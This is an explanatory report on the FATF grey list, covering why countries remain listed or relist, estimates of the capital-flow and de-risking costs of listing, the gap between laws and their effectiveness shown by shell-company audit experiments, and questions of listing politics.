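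Việt Tân's *Việt Nam vẫn bị giữ lại trong danh sách "xám FATF"* (2026), a commentary on the opposition party's website, offers a less charitable explanation. Vietnam has tried many senior officials for corruption, which shows that its investigators can pursue powerful people when the leadership wants them to. A working system for identifying the real owners of companies and property would operate all the time and could expose the assets of officials still in power. Việt Tân asks whether conflicts of interest have slowed the reforms, but concedes that there is not enough evidence of deliberate obstruction. Because this explanation comes from the government's opponents, it is best read as a hypothesis. It is consistent with the fact that a regime for accurate ownership information was still among Vietnam's outstanding items three years after listing.

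Haiti and South Sudan have both been on the list since June 2021 and missed all their deadlines, but FATF treats them differently. It recognises Haiti's political commitment and its efforts amid a social, economic and security crisis. In the year to June 2026, Haiti completed one more item, an assessment of its money laundering and terrorist financing risks, and had six headings left. FATF describes South Sudan's progress as limited and asks it to demonstrate strong political and institutional commitment. South Sudan still needs to finish setting up a working financial intelligence unit, which suggests a lack of capacity, but FATF's request suggests that FATF also doubts the government's will. The two countries can thus be late for different reasons, and in South Sudan's case the reasons are hard to separate, even for FATF.

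### Complete, but impossible to inspect

Syria and Yemen have stayed on the list longest because of war, not a lack of capacity or willingness. Both joined in February 2010, and in June 2014 FATF found that both had substantially addressed their action plans "at a technical level". They then needed only an on-site visit, but war made one too dangerous. In June 2026 FATF was still reprinting its February 2023 promise to visit at the earliest possible date.

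Bashar al-Assad's government, which made Syria's commitment and carried out the reforms, fell in December 2024. Inspectors visiting now would be checking whether a new government was sustaining measures that its predecessor adopted more than a decade ago.

FATF has good reason not to waive the visit, since laws on paper are least likely to work during a war. But it offers no other means of verification, so the two countries cannot leave the list through their own efforts. The Democratic Republic of the Congo faced a similar obstacle in June 2026, when FATF said a public health situation might affect the timing of its visit. The country left the list four months later, so any delay was short.

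### Countries that come back

Countries often return to the list after leaving. FATF released Vietnam from monitoring in February 2014 and listed it again nine years later. Pakistan left in 2015 and returned three years later. Of the 18 countries on the grey list after October 2026, 11 had left before: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Venezuela and Vietnam. All of them first left between 2013 and 2018. If FATF counts each listing separately, its total of 99 removals includes all these earlier exits.

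A country may be listed a second time without having let its reforms lapse. Several of these countries first left the list before the reviews began to cover effectiveness in 2015, so they could have kept every law they passed to earn that release and still have failed the later test.

All 11 countries returned to the list about eight to 12 years after their release. Mutual evaluations have typically been about that far apart, so the timing probably reflects when assessors next looked closely at a country rather than when its controls weakened. If controls weakened soon after release, banks and other governments may have gone most of a decade without a public warning.

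## How does listing put pressure on a country, and what does it cost?

FATF attaches no penalty to grey-listing, so any pressure on a listed country has to come from others. The political scientist Julia Morse argues that it comes mainly from banks. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) calls the mechanism market enforcement. FATF publishes information about a country's risk, banks and investors restrict the country's access to money, and its government changes the law to regain that access.

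### Why banks react to a list that asks little of them

Banks take the FATF list seriously because their regulators can punish them. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse put fines for weak money laundering controls at close to $2 billion in 2021. Regulators fined Standard Chartered $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Regulators expect banks to examine riskier customers more closely, but nobody agrees on how to measure a country's risk. The FATF list gives banks a ready-made measure that is easy to put into a scoring model.

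FATF words its announcements mildly, but Morse points out that the list damages the reputations of middle-income economies by grouping them with countries such as Syria and Yemen.

A bank can drop a customer it doesn't believe is a criminal if the customer brings in too little revenue. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) describes how a bank weighs the revenue from each customer against the cost of checking the customer and the possible cost of a fine. Closer checks make a fine less likely but cost more. When FATF lists the customer's country, the risk of a fine goes up however much checking the bank does, so the bank checks more. One British bank estimated that enhanced checks could add between £7,000 and £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account that would otherwise cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. An honest small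 bank in Valdora, the invented country with the ten-item action plan, might not bring in enough business to cover that.

Part of banks' reaction to a listing is automatic. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, explain that many banks build country ratings into their payment software and typically update them only when FATF publishes its list. The software may then hold a payment for an employee to review when it would previously have let it through. The payment arrives late and costs more to process, even if the employee finds nothing wrong.

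These costs become political when local banks complain about them. Morse found that in many listed countries the banking association raised the alarm, sometimes with senior politicians who had never heard of FATF. This is unusual, since banks seldom ask for stricter regulation. In the Philippines, the companies that handle migrants' transfers home also campaigned for new laws. Foreign banks' lending to the Philippines changed little when FATF first grey-listed it, but fell steeply once FATF threatened a more serious listing. Lending to Turkey fell too, but FATF was also threatening to suspend its membership, so Turkey's reforms may owe as much to that threat as to pressure from the banks.

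### Did listed countries change their laws sooner?

Morse's strongest evidence is the spread of laws that make financing terrorism a crime. Fewer than ten countries had such a law in 2001. About 20 had a strong one in 2009, and more than 100 did by 2015. FATF issued the first list under its current process in February 2010, just as the rapid growth began.

In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 percent of those it never listed. But by Morse's estimate, a listed country was almost certain to have a strong law after 60 months, while an unlisted one had about a 25 percent chance. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, took longer to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

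Morse also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. This roughly fits the gap between 25 and almost 100 percent if "eight times" refers to the chance of adoption in any given month. If 25 percent of unlisted countries adopt a law within 60 months, a monthly chance eight times as high would mean that about 90 percent of listed countries adopt one in the same period.

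This is good evidence that listing speeds up legislation, but weaker evidence that market pressure is the reason. Action plans asked for such laws by set dates, and FATF could escalate if they did not appear, so a government had reason to act even if no foreign banker had noticed the listing. Morse's best reply is that countries moved quickest where cross-border banking mattered most. That is what we should expect if banks were driving the change, but also if governments merely feared that banks would react. A threat can work without anyone having to carry it out, so the findings about laws could be right even if listed countries lost very little money. (Whether the new laws reduced crime is a separate question.)

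### Fewer payments and loans?

Morse also tried to measure the financial loss directly, using data on lending between banks. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), summarise the result as a fall of around 15 to 16 percent. The sample covered 39 countries between 2010 and 2015, of which only ten were grey-listed.

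That result depends heavily on which countries are included. Most listed countries dropped out of the sample because they lacked some economic statistics, such as public debt, that were used as controls. Removing those controls allows a comparison of 47 listed countries with 88 that FATF did not list. The estimated fall then shrinks to between 2 and 3 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Removing the controls makes almost no difference within the original sample, so the change must come from the additional countries.

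The true effect might be small, plausibly because large banks already screen customers against dozens of other official lists and buy detailed profiles of individual clients from specialist companies. FATF's listing of Valdora may not add much if a bank already knows who owns a Valdoran exporter and whom it trades with.

Payment data give the market account more support. Collin and his co-authors used monthly counts of payments between customers in every country connected to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions, from 2004 to mid-2014. After a country joined the grey list, the number of payments it received from the rest of the world fell by 7 to 10 percent, while the number it sent showed no consistent change. They registered their hypotheses publicly before the analysis, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

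The SWIFT figures measure the number of payments, not their value. If banks mainly turned away small transfers, a country could lose 10 percent of its incoming payments but much less than 10 percent of their value. Collin and colleagues also found only limited evidence of an effect on trade or other flows.

Collin et al. did not find that payments fell most from countries with strict regulators, which fits badly with the theory that banks cut back because they fear their regulators. Payments were more likely to fall from countries whose own controls were weak. Stebunovs (2025), in the Federal Reserve discussion paper *Clean Money, High Costs?*, found that money laundering risk affects the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. Banks in strict countries may therefore be charging more for risky payments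 rather than refusing them, though neither paper tested this directly.

### How much foreign capital stays away?

The most quoted estimate comes from the IMF paper by Kida and Paetzold, which studied capital inflows, meaning foreigners' direct investment in businesses, purchases of shares and bonds, and loans and other credit. The data ran from 2000 to 2017 and covered 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed.

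Their main problem was separating the effect of listing from everything else that moves capital, such as American interest rates or a country's credit rating. They built 2,842 possible control variables and used the lasso, a technique that discards variables that explain little. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets of variables constant.

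Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP around the time of a listing (95 percent confidence interval about 4.6 to 10.5). Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows each fell by roughly 3 to 4 percent of GDP. The interval only expresses uncertainty about the average, so the decline in an individual country could be well outside it, although Kida and Paetzold interpret it as the range of declines that most listed countries experience.

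An average fall of 7.6 percent is large for a list that forbids nothing. Kida and Paetzold compare it with the global financial crisis, when only about a quarter of emerging and developing economies had a larger quarterly fall.

Lagarda and Verastegui studied more listings, using a sample of 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, with most of the data from 2005 to 2022. They used the lasso and a more flexible machine-learning method that does not assume a few variables explain most of the movement. With the flexible method, they estimated that capital inflows fell by 2.3 percent of GDP in the quarters around listing, and that incoming bank transfers, measured separately, fell by 1.8 percent. When they looked only for a sudden drop in the quarter of publication, they found falls of 1.4 and 1.25 percent.

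Both papers compare the flows in a quarter with GDP in the same quarter. Suppose that Valdora has a GDP of $60 billion a year, or $15 billion a quarter. The estimates for capital inflows would then mean the following:

| Estimate | Fall, as a share of quarterly GDP | Fall in Valdora, per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold, seven quarters centred on listing | 7.6% | $1,140 million |
| Kida and Paetzold, three quarters centred on listing | 4.8% | $720 million |
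| Lagarda and Verastegui, average around listing | 2.3% | $345 million |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, drop at publication | 1.4% | $210 million |

These losses are not equal to lost national income. If a foreign bank does not lend a Valdoran company $100 million, the company has less to invest now but also no $100 million debt to repay later. The damage depends on what the money would have paid for, which neither paper measured.

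Lagarda and Verastegui also put the annual loss at about 1 percent of GDP, made up of 0.6 percent for capital that fails to arrive and 0.4 percent for additional capital that leaves. The quarterly figures for the same flows are 2.3 and 1.8 percent, about four times as large, so the annual total appears to count only one quarter's loss. If the effect lasted a full year, the total would be nearer 4 percent. Their outflow figures are also less reliable than their inflow figures. The estimated change in bank outflows at publication has opposite signs in different parts of the paper, though it is not statistically significant either way.

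Results for other indicators are mixed. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, found that listing was correlated with worse results on several economic and financial measures, mainly between 2008 and 2015. In later years, some of the correlations were with better results, such as stock market growth and fewer bad bank loans. One suggested reason is that from February 2016 FATF added only countries that had committed to an action plan, so investors may have started to see a listing as a sign that reform was coming. These are only correlations, and a country's stock market can rise for many reasons unrelated to FATF.

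People also often quote a loss of $38 billion for Pakistan. This figure is much weaker evidence than an estimate based on dozens of listings, because any total for a single country depends on a guess about how its economy would have grown if it had not been listed, and nobody can check that guess.

### Why the estimates disagree

The gap between 7.6 and 2.3 percent is not mainly due to the rich countries in the newer sample. Lagarda and Verastegui found a fall of 1.2 percent in advanced economies and only 2.5 percent in emerging and developing economies.

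The choice of period explains more of the difference. Kida and Paetzold's estimate rose to 8.2 percent when they widened their window to nine quarters and fell to 4.8 percent when they narrowed it to three. A wider window includes investors who react early or late, but also unrelated events near the time of the listing. Even the estimate from the narrow window is about twice as high as the newer one.

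The small number of listings may account for some of the rest. Listings made up only 0.7 percent of Kida and Paetzold's observations, so a few countries with severe capital flight could have a large effect on the average. They tried to correct for this by adding artificial listings modelled on the real ones and by removing some of the other observations. The estimates stayed between 6.3 and 7.5 percent, so the result does not depend on the exact balance of the sample, but artificial listings are not evidence of how additional real countries would have fared.

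A deeper problem is that countries often have other troubles when FATF lists them. State capture in South Africa, for example, could have put off investors even without a grey list. Controls for growth or credit ratings account for part of this, but a scandal can frighten investors before it affects either.

Lagarda and Verastegui try to deal with this problem by looking for a sudden drop. Corruption that has built up over years is unlikely to get abruptly worse in the same quarter that FATF publishes its decision, so a sharp fall in that quarter suggests that the listing caused it. As a check, they reassigned the countries' listing dates to other FATF meetings 500 times. The false dates produced estimates centred on zero, and the real estimates lay far outside their usual range.

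The quarterly data make the comparison less precise, however. FATF published its 2026 summer list on 19 June, less than two weeks before the April-to-June quarter ended. The method counts that whole quarter as after the listing, although most of the quarter's money had already moved. For June listings, at least, part of the supposed reaction to publication must have happened before publication.

Investors are quite likely to react before a country is listed, because listing is seldom a surprise. They can read the country's mutual evaluation long before the observation period ends. Kida and Paetzold found that capital outflows surged a few quarters before listing, perhaps because residents knew about the problems sooner than foreigners did. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital inflows fell by 1.6 percent of GDP measured from the first public announcement, and by 1.4 percent measured from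 the formal listing. Measuring only from the listing date misses these early losses.

Some of the missing money may also have moved through cash, informal transfer networks or cryptocurrency. People who can't easily use a bank may turn to these, and neither set of capital-flow data records them properly. Kida and Paetzold checked the errors and omissions in countries' international accounts, where hidden flows tend to show up. The errors and omissions rose slightly around listing, but far too little to explain the fall in recorded inflows.

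The evidence favours a moderate loss for the average emerging economy, closer to 2 percent of quarterly GDP than to 7.6. The newer, lower estimate rests on more listings and holds up under several methods. Even that figure is tentative, because Morse's lending result disappeared in a larger sample.

The average loss is also a poor guide to what will happen to a particular country. *The impact of blacklists on external deposits* (Jonsson, Pettersson and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect of the same blacklist varied by country, depending in part on the structure of the economy. Lagarda and Verastegui found larger losses in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. A finance minister whose economy relies on foreign banks should plan for more than the average loss.

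### Does the money come back?

Delisting brings some of the money back quickly. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that capital inflows rise by about 0.9 percent of quarterly GDP at delisting, compared with the fall of 1.4 percent at listing. Across their measures and specifications, the rise makes up for roughly 40 to 70 percent of the earlier fall.

The shortfall has been attributed to the cost of rebuilding relationships between banks. A foreign bank can close a Valdoran bank's account with a letter. To reopen it, someone there has to investigate the Valdoran bank again, negotiate terms and persuade a risk committee that the business is worth having. The foreign bank may not try if a competitor has taken over the profitable customers in the meantime.

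Listed countries may eventually recover more than the range of 40 to 70 percent suggests. Lagarda and Verastegui's widest comparison covers only about a year and a half on either side of delisting, so the figure excludes any money that returned later. Some money could also return before delisting, because the announcement of an on-site visit gives investors several months' notice.

Inflows may recover while a country is still on the list. Kida and Paetzold found that they fell sharply at listing and rebounded within the following year. They suggest that foreign investors overreact at first because they don't know how local firms or other investors will cope, and then correct themselves. If this pattern is typical, much of the recovery would happen before delisting, so a country could regain its former level of investment with only a small rise at delisting.

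Other losses seem to last longer. Official development assistance appears to fall while a country is on the grey list and to stay lower after it leaves, though the fall in World Bank aid disappears under some statistical methods. A delisted country may also remain on other lists, such as the European Union's list of high-risk countries, until the EU makes a separate legal decision to remove it. Banks can also keep a country's risk rating high until their next review or longer.

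Morse sees this as a general weakness of market enforcement. A government can lift its sanctions, but it can't order private companies to return. After governments eased sanctions on Iran, many companies were still unwilling to do business there. An AI authority that relied on cloud providers or investors to enforce a designation could find that they still avoid a developer after its release.

### Who pays?

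Listing often harms people who have no power to pass the missing law. A migrant who sends $200 home each month has no influence over how her country's prosecutors handle money laundering, but may have to pay a higher fee or find another way to send the money. Such transfers are also among the least profitable for a bank to check by hand.

Much of the damage comes through de-risking. Collin and his co-authors describe reports that many money transfer companies in the United States, Britain and Australia had lost their bank accounts. Australia's financial intelligence agency found that transfers between Australia and six countries (Somalia and five in Asia) fell in 2014 and 2015, and it blamed de-risking. Charities also reported that cautious banks were making it harder for them to send money abroad.

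Businesses need these banking links too. In a 2014 International Chamber of Commerce survey of 298 banks in 127 countries, over 31 percent said they had ended relationships because of the rising cost of compliance. More than 40 percent considered anti-money-laundering rules a significant obstacle to trade finance, the short-term credit and guarantees that let importers and exporters do business without having to trust each other.

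According to Morse, some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have only one, which can charge more because it has no competition. For a time, no international bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. For a small island economy that imports most of its goods, losing the last international bank is much worse than a 2 percent fall in capital inflows.

The grey list is not the only cause of these problems. The surveys concern money laundering rules in general, which apply to customers in every country. Morse notes that newer capital requirements for banks have also contributed to the loss of correspondent accounts. Some small countries would probably have lost banks anyway because they generate so little business. But grey-listing adds to the cost of serving a country, and where profits are already thin, a small increase may make a bank leave.

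In Morse's view, FATF did not fully foresee these effects when it introduced the current process in 2010. It now advises against de-risking, but a bank has little reason to follow that advice when it would gain only the profit from a few small accounts and would have to pay the whole fine if one of them belonged to a criminal.

Reform itself has economic effects, which comparing a country's economy on and off the list can miss. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny studied FATF evaluations rather than listings. They found that stronger policies against money laundering reduced trade between two countries by 4 percent, mostly in goods that launderers can use to disguise payments, and increased foreign direct investment by 8 percent. Trade fell less when the two countries' policies became more alike. A country that completes its action plan may therefore end up with more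 foreign investment than before FATF listed it, while some of its exporters and importers do less business.

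## Do listed countries fix the problem or only meet the checklist?

Listing speeds up legislation, but a law against money laundering achieves little unless people apply it. FATF's own leaders have doubted that people do. In 2019 its executive secretary, David Lewis, said that banks' preventive measures had a "100% failure rate". Two years later its president, Marcus Pleyer, complained that most supervisors and compliance officers check the paperwork and neglect the real risks. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes both men to explain why the effect of the rules needs testing. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) made a similar criticism of governments, saying that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and do not focus on results. If that is also true of listed countries,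 FATF may be releasing governments whose new laws and institutions have done little to reduce money laundering.

### The gap between laws and results

FATF's 2022 report covered 120 countries with completed evaluations. Its passing grades were "compliant" and "largely compliant" for laws, and "high" and "substantial" for effectiveness.

| Average share of passing grades | Laws | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
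| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 countries | 76% | 21% |
| All 120 countries, company ownership only | 52% | 9% |

The average country therefore passed about 30 of the 40 Recommendations but only two of the 11 outcomes. A harsher standard for effectiveness does not explain the gap. A country can pass an outcome with a "substantial" rating while still needing moderate improvements, but it fails a Recommendation if its law has moderate shortcomings.

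Part of the gap comes from how FATF compiled the figures. When a country fixes its laws after an evaluation, FATF raises its technical grades but doesn't change its effectiveness grades until the next evaluation. The table therefore compares recent laws with older results. On the Recommendation about assessing risk, for example, 51 percent of countries passed at their evaluation and 75 percent after the updates. If pass rates on the other Recommendations rose as much, the updates would account for a little under half of the overall gap, and the remainder would still be large.

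The Basel AML Index, an annual ranking of countries by their risk of money laundering, also suggests that technical compliance can improve without effectiveness improving. WealthBriefing reported that the 2024 edition found a 12 percent improvement in technical compliance. According to Family Wealth Report, average effectiveness was 28 percent, down from 30 percent in 2021, and was lowest for investigations, prosecutions and penalties, at 20 percent. The average could have fallen without any country getting worse, because most of the countries FATF had yet to evaluate in 2022 belonged only to regional bodies, where grades are lower, and adding them would lower the average.

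The average risk score in *Basel AML Index 2025* fell from 5.30 to 5.28 on a ten-point scale, a change Boguslavska and Guy (2025) call "basically insignificant". They stress that the index measures a country's exposure to money laundering and its defences against it, not how much money criminals launder there.

### Grades after delisting

The obvious test of the grey list is whether countries that have left it earn better effectiveness grades at their next evaluation, but few have been graded again yet. FATF introduced these grades in 2013, and most countries will get their second set only in the round that began in 2024.

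By late May 2026, FATF (2026) listed grades from the new round of assessments for seven countries. Of these, only Serbia had been on the grey list, from February 2018 to June 2019. In December 2025, assessors graded Serbia "substantial" on four of the first six outcomes, including company ownership, and "moderate" on the other two. With those grades, Serbia could not be referred under either effectiveness test, whatever it scored on the remaining five outcomes. Its grade on company ownership was higher than those of Belgium, Italy, Malaysia and Singapore.

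Serbia's result shows that a delisted country can have working controls six years later. The listing may not have produced them, because Serbia was also seeking to join the European Union, which has its own rules on money laundering.

Countries that left the list earlier have a worse record. Eleven are back on it, although several first left before FATF's reviews covered effectiveness. The 14 percent average for countries outside FATF probably includes dozens that had already left the list, since more than 60 countries had done so by 2022.

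Countries that left the grey list more recently look better in the Basel index. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Key findings of the Basel AML Index 2025* (2025) reports that seven of the ten countries with the largest improvements in 2025 left the list that year. But the index draws on FATF's own grades, so it is not an independent check on whether a country's new laws work. A country can improve its score by passing the laws FATF wanted.

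### Trying to buy an anonymous company

A more independent check is to try what a criminal would try and see whether it works. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman did this with shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Whether the authorities can find a shell company's real owner often depends on whether the firm that set it up asked its customer for identification.

The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his business confidential, and asked what documents he would need, but the researchers stopped before buying anything. They counted a firm as fully compliant if it demanded a certified copy of an official photo ID, and as non-compliant if it offered a company without asking for any identification.

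The researchers assigned the emails at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect the customer and not the firm. Some consultants came from countries with little corruption, such as Norway. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption and said they worked in government procurement. A third group said they worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, which international guidance treats as a warning sign for terrorist financing.

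Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any identification at all. Firms outside the United States offered the suspicious procurement consultant an anonymous company in 8.9 percent of attempts, almost the same as the 8.7 percent for the harmless-looking customer. They offered one to the supposed charity worker less often, in 5.4 percent of attempts.

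Surprisingly, anonymous companies were easiest to get in rich countries. On average, a customer would have to approach only about eight firms there to get one offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article by Allred, Findley and colleagues on 1,639 firms, likewise found less compliance in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) than in developing countries. American firms rarely answered, but 41.5 percent of those that did required no documents. Only ten of 1,722 American firms asked for certified documents.

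The firms' silence is weak evidence that they were screening out suspicious customers. When the researchers sent a harmless enquiry to firms that had never replied, more than 90 percent ignored that too.

The experiment casts doubt on FATF's rules in general but gives some support to its pressure on particular countries. FATF listed the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Israel as non-cooperative in 2000, and no firm in any of them offered an anonymous company in the experiment. Many firms in the Cayman Islands asked for certified documents, so the good result there was not merely due to unanswered emails. But the Philippines, also listed in 2000, ranked near the bottom. Later work by Findley and colleagues found that firms behaved better in countries whose laws were stricter in 2010, but strictness accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation between countries.

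The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Governments had tightened their ownership rules since the first round, but offers of an anonymous company rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, which may mean some firms had become more careful. The pool of firms had changed too, so the safest conclusion is that a decade of new rules brought no visible improvement.

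Many countries had spent that decade building public registers of company owners. The experiment tested only what the firms asked for, so it would miss any benefit from these registers. But the registers did not verify what people entered. For example, the British one listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

### Counting activity

FATF's effectiveness grades don't measure crime either. Assessors look at whether supervisors and investigators do their jobs and courts convict, and then judge how well the system works. Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter, three academics who studied the evaluations, described the system in 2014 as a Potemkin village, a facade built to impress. They argued that the evaluators had no usable measure of how much laundering took place and made no serious attempt to weigh the costs of the rules against the benefits. Without such a measure,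 an evaluator can establish that a country has working anti-laundering institutions, but not that they reduce laundering.

Ronald Pol, a researcher based in New Zealand, similarly objects to the word "outcomes". He argues that most of FATF's 11 outcomes describe activities or outputs, whereas a real outcome would be less drug trafficking, fraud or corruption. In 2020 he estimated that the global anti-money-laundering system interfered with less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that complying with it cost more than a hundred times what governments recovered from criminals.

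Those numbers are less reliable than the argument behind them, because nobody knows the total amount of criminal money and any percentage of it is a rough guess. Confiscation figures also leave out whatever the rules prevent. If a trafficker gives up on a deal because no bank will take his cash, nothing is confiscated even though the rules worked. But supporters of the rules can't assume that this happens often. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which presents the findings of a conference of officials, banks and researchers, concedes that compliance spending runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year while "the preventive effect goes unmeasured".

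Activity is also hard to interpret. If money laundering convictions in a country double, the cause may be better policing or more laundering. Findley and colleagues object to counting prosecutions and seizures because the totals reveal little about undetected offences. Their experiment shows that better measures are possible for at least some of the rules. It tests whether a would-be criminal can get what he needs, and a country can't improve its result by holding more inspections.

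### How box-ticking arises

A country can tick boxes without acting in bad faith. Suppose prosecutors in the invented country of Valdora convict 100 drug dealers and five money launderers a year, and FATF wants more laundering cases. The prosecutors could add a laundering charge against every dealer who spent his earnings, and report 105 laundering convictions the next year without catching one more criminal. Officials who launder bribes through foreign companies would be no more likely to be caught. FATF tries to prevent this by requiring cases "in line with risk", but reviewers still have to judge whether the mix of cases is right.

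Inspections can also meet the checklist without fixing the problem. An inspector who needs 200 visits by December will choose small offices close to the capital and check that each has a written policy. A month spent on one large law firm with difficult clients would count as a single visit.

Deadlines encourage governments to start with laws, which they can finish sooner than complex prosecutions. An approaching evaluation also affects when governments complete their national risk assessments, which are supposed to identify where problems lie so that police and supervisors can be directed there. FATF looked at 59 countries and found that nearly two thirds had completed theirs in the year before the assessors' visit, which left little time to act on the findings. For more than half of the countries with an assessment, it was their first.

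The evidence also favours the country. A listed government writes its own progress reports and chooses which cases to describe, and the on-site team then spends two days with officials who were expecting it. The reviewers can reject weak evidence, but they have little chance of finding what the government left out. The shell company emails worked because the firms didn't know anyone was testing them. An AI regulator could test a developer's safeguards in the same way.

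The same problem then appears in banks. A supervisor that has to show FATF it inspects banks will look for something it can document, such as complete customer files, so banks learn to keep complete files. In the experiment, firms told about FATF's rules were not significantly more likely to follow them. But when the emails to American firms mentioned enforcement by the tax authority, offers of an anonymous company fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Firms seem more likely to follow a rule when they believe that someone who can punish them might check.

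### Laws that go too far

Some governments do more than FATF asks, for reasons of their own. FATF's rules on terrorist financing cover charities because terrorists have raised money through them. A government can use these rules against charities that criticize it, by demanding the names of their donors, freezing their accounts or closing them down, and say that an international body requires it.

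Nicaragua is the clearest case. FATF put it on the grey list in February 2020. In 2022 its government closed well over a thousand non-profit organisations, many of them for alleged breaches of financial reporting rules. FATF publicly expressed concern that its standards were being misapplied to suppress the non-profit sector. It still removed Nicaragua from the list that October because the country had completed its action plan. The plan dealt with matters such as supervision and company ownership, so FATF had no grounds under it to keep Nicaragua listed over its treatment of charities.

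Something similar happened in Serbia, which did well in its recent evaluation. In July 2020, a year after the country left the grey list, its anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the account records of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including human rights groups and journalists. United Nations human rights experts objected that Serbia was misusing powers meant to combat terrorist financing. A government can use an effective financial intelligence unit against anyone it wants to investigate, not only criminals.

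An action plan does little to discourage overly harsh rules on charities because reviewers mostly look for what is missing. They record a gap if a country has no such rules, but if the rules are too harsh, somebody has to notice the harm and persuade FATF that they breach its standards. FATF made that easier in November 2023, when it revised its Recommendation on non-profits to require focused and proportionate measures that do not unduly disrupt legitimate charity. Its criticism of Venezuela's law a year later shows that it is willing to object while a country is still on the list, when an objection carries more weight.

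### Have FATF's reforms helped?

FATF has responded to the box-ticking criticism mainly by changing what it assesses. It added the effectiveness grades in 2013, but its ministers acknowledged in the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022) that effectiveness had "not yet been achieved across all countries". In the current round, follow-up concentrates on specific actions from the roadmap. According to FATF, a country that doesn't carry them out within three years automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of concern.

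The table shows the first results of the new round. The American grades come from the evaluation FATF published on 1 December 2026, as reported in *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026).

| Country | Passing grades on the first six outcomes | Company ownership | Non-financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 | High | Moderate |
| Belgium | 1 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Italy | 4 | Moderate | Moderate |
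| Latvia | 5 | High | Moderate |
| Malaysia | 3 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Serbia | 4 | Substantial | Moderate |
| Singapore | 5 | Moderate | Substantial |
| United States | 4 | Low | Low |

Three of the eight countries passed on company ownership, compared with 9 percent of countries in the 2022 report. Only one passed on non-financial firms, such as law firms and estate agents. The higher pass rate on company ownership is limited evidence of progress, because eight mostly wealthy countries are a poor sample of the world. The first six outcomes also leave out prosecutions and confiscation, where results have been especially weak.

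Comparing a country with its own past is more informative. Between 2016 and 2026, Austria rose from moderate to high on company ownership and from low to moderate on its use of financial intelligence, but fell from substantial to moderate on international cooperation. The United States passed on eight outcomes in 2016, according to FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), and on nine in 2026. The extra pass may not reflect any improvement, because the old methodology assessed the supervision of banks and non-financial firms together and the new one assesses them separately. Poor supervision of lawyers and estate agents therefore no longer lowers the rating of a country that supervises its banks well.

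The American record on company ownership is the best evidence that effectiveness grades are worth having. In 2016 the United States had a low effectiveness grade in this area. Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act, and from January 2024 companies had to report their real owners to the Treasury. That year FATF raised the country's grade for the relevant law from non-compliant to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). Domestic companies had already filed about 15 million reports when the Treasury exempted them in March 2025. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The original rule would have covered 32 million companies, according to Pycraft, while the assessors estimated that the current rule covers about 11,667 foreign companies a year.

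FATF has now lowered the technical grade to partially compliant. The effectiveness grade is still low, as it was ten years ago. The technical grades alone would suggest a major reform in 2024 and a reversal two years later, but the effectiveness grades show no lasting change in whether American authorities could readily find out who owned a company.

A more accurate grade does not by itself change what a government does. In its new roadmap for the United States, FATF asks the country to end the exemption for US owners and to make reliable ownership information available to federal authorities within three years. The Treasury had already settled on the opposite policy, so the roadmap will be an early test of whether results-oriented follow-up can get an unwilling government to comply.

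## Are listing and delisting decided on the merits?

FATF gave the United States its lowest effectiveness grade on company ownership in both 2016 and 2026, but did not put it on the grey list. After the 2026 evaluation, Pycraft reported, the country went into enhanced follow-up, which is closer monitoring without listing. Financial Mail's *The hypocrisy behind greylisting* (2023), published in South Africa days before FATF listed the country, pointed out that FATF had put 65 jurisdictions on one of its lists between 2010 and 2020. None belonged to the G7, and only two, Argentina and Turkey, belonged to the G20. (The count seems to leave out Indonesia, another G20 country, which was listed in 2010.) A random draw of 65 from some 200 jurisdictions would include about two G7 members and six G20 members.

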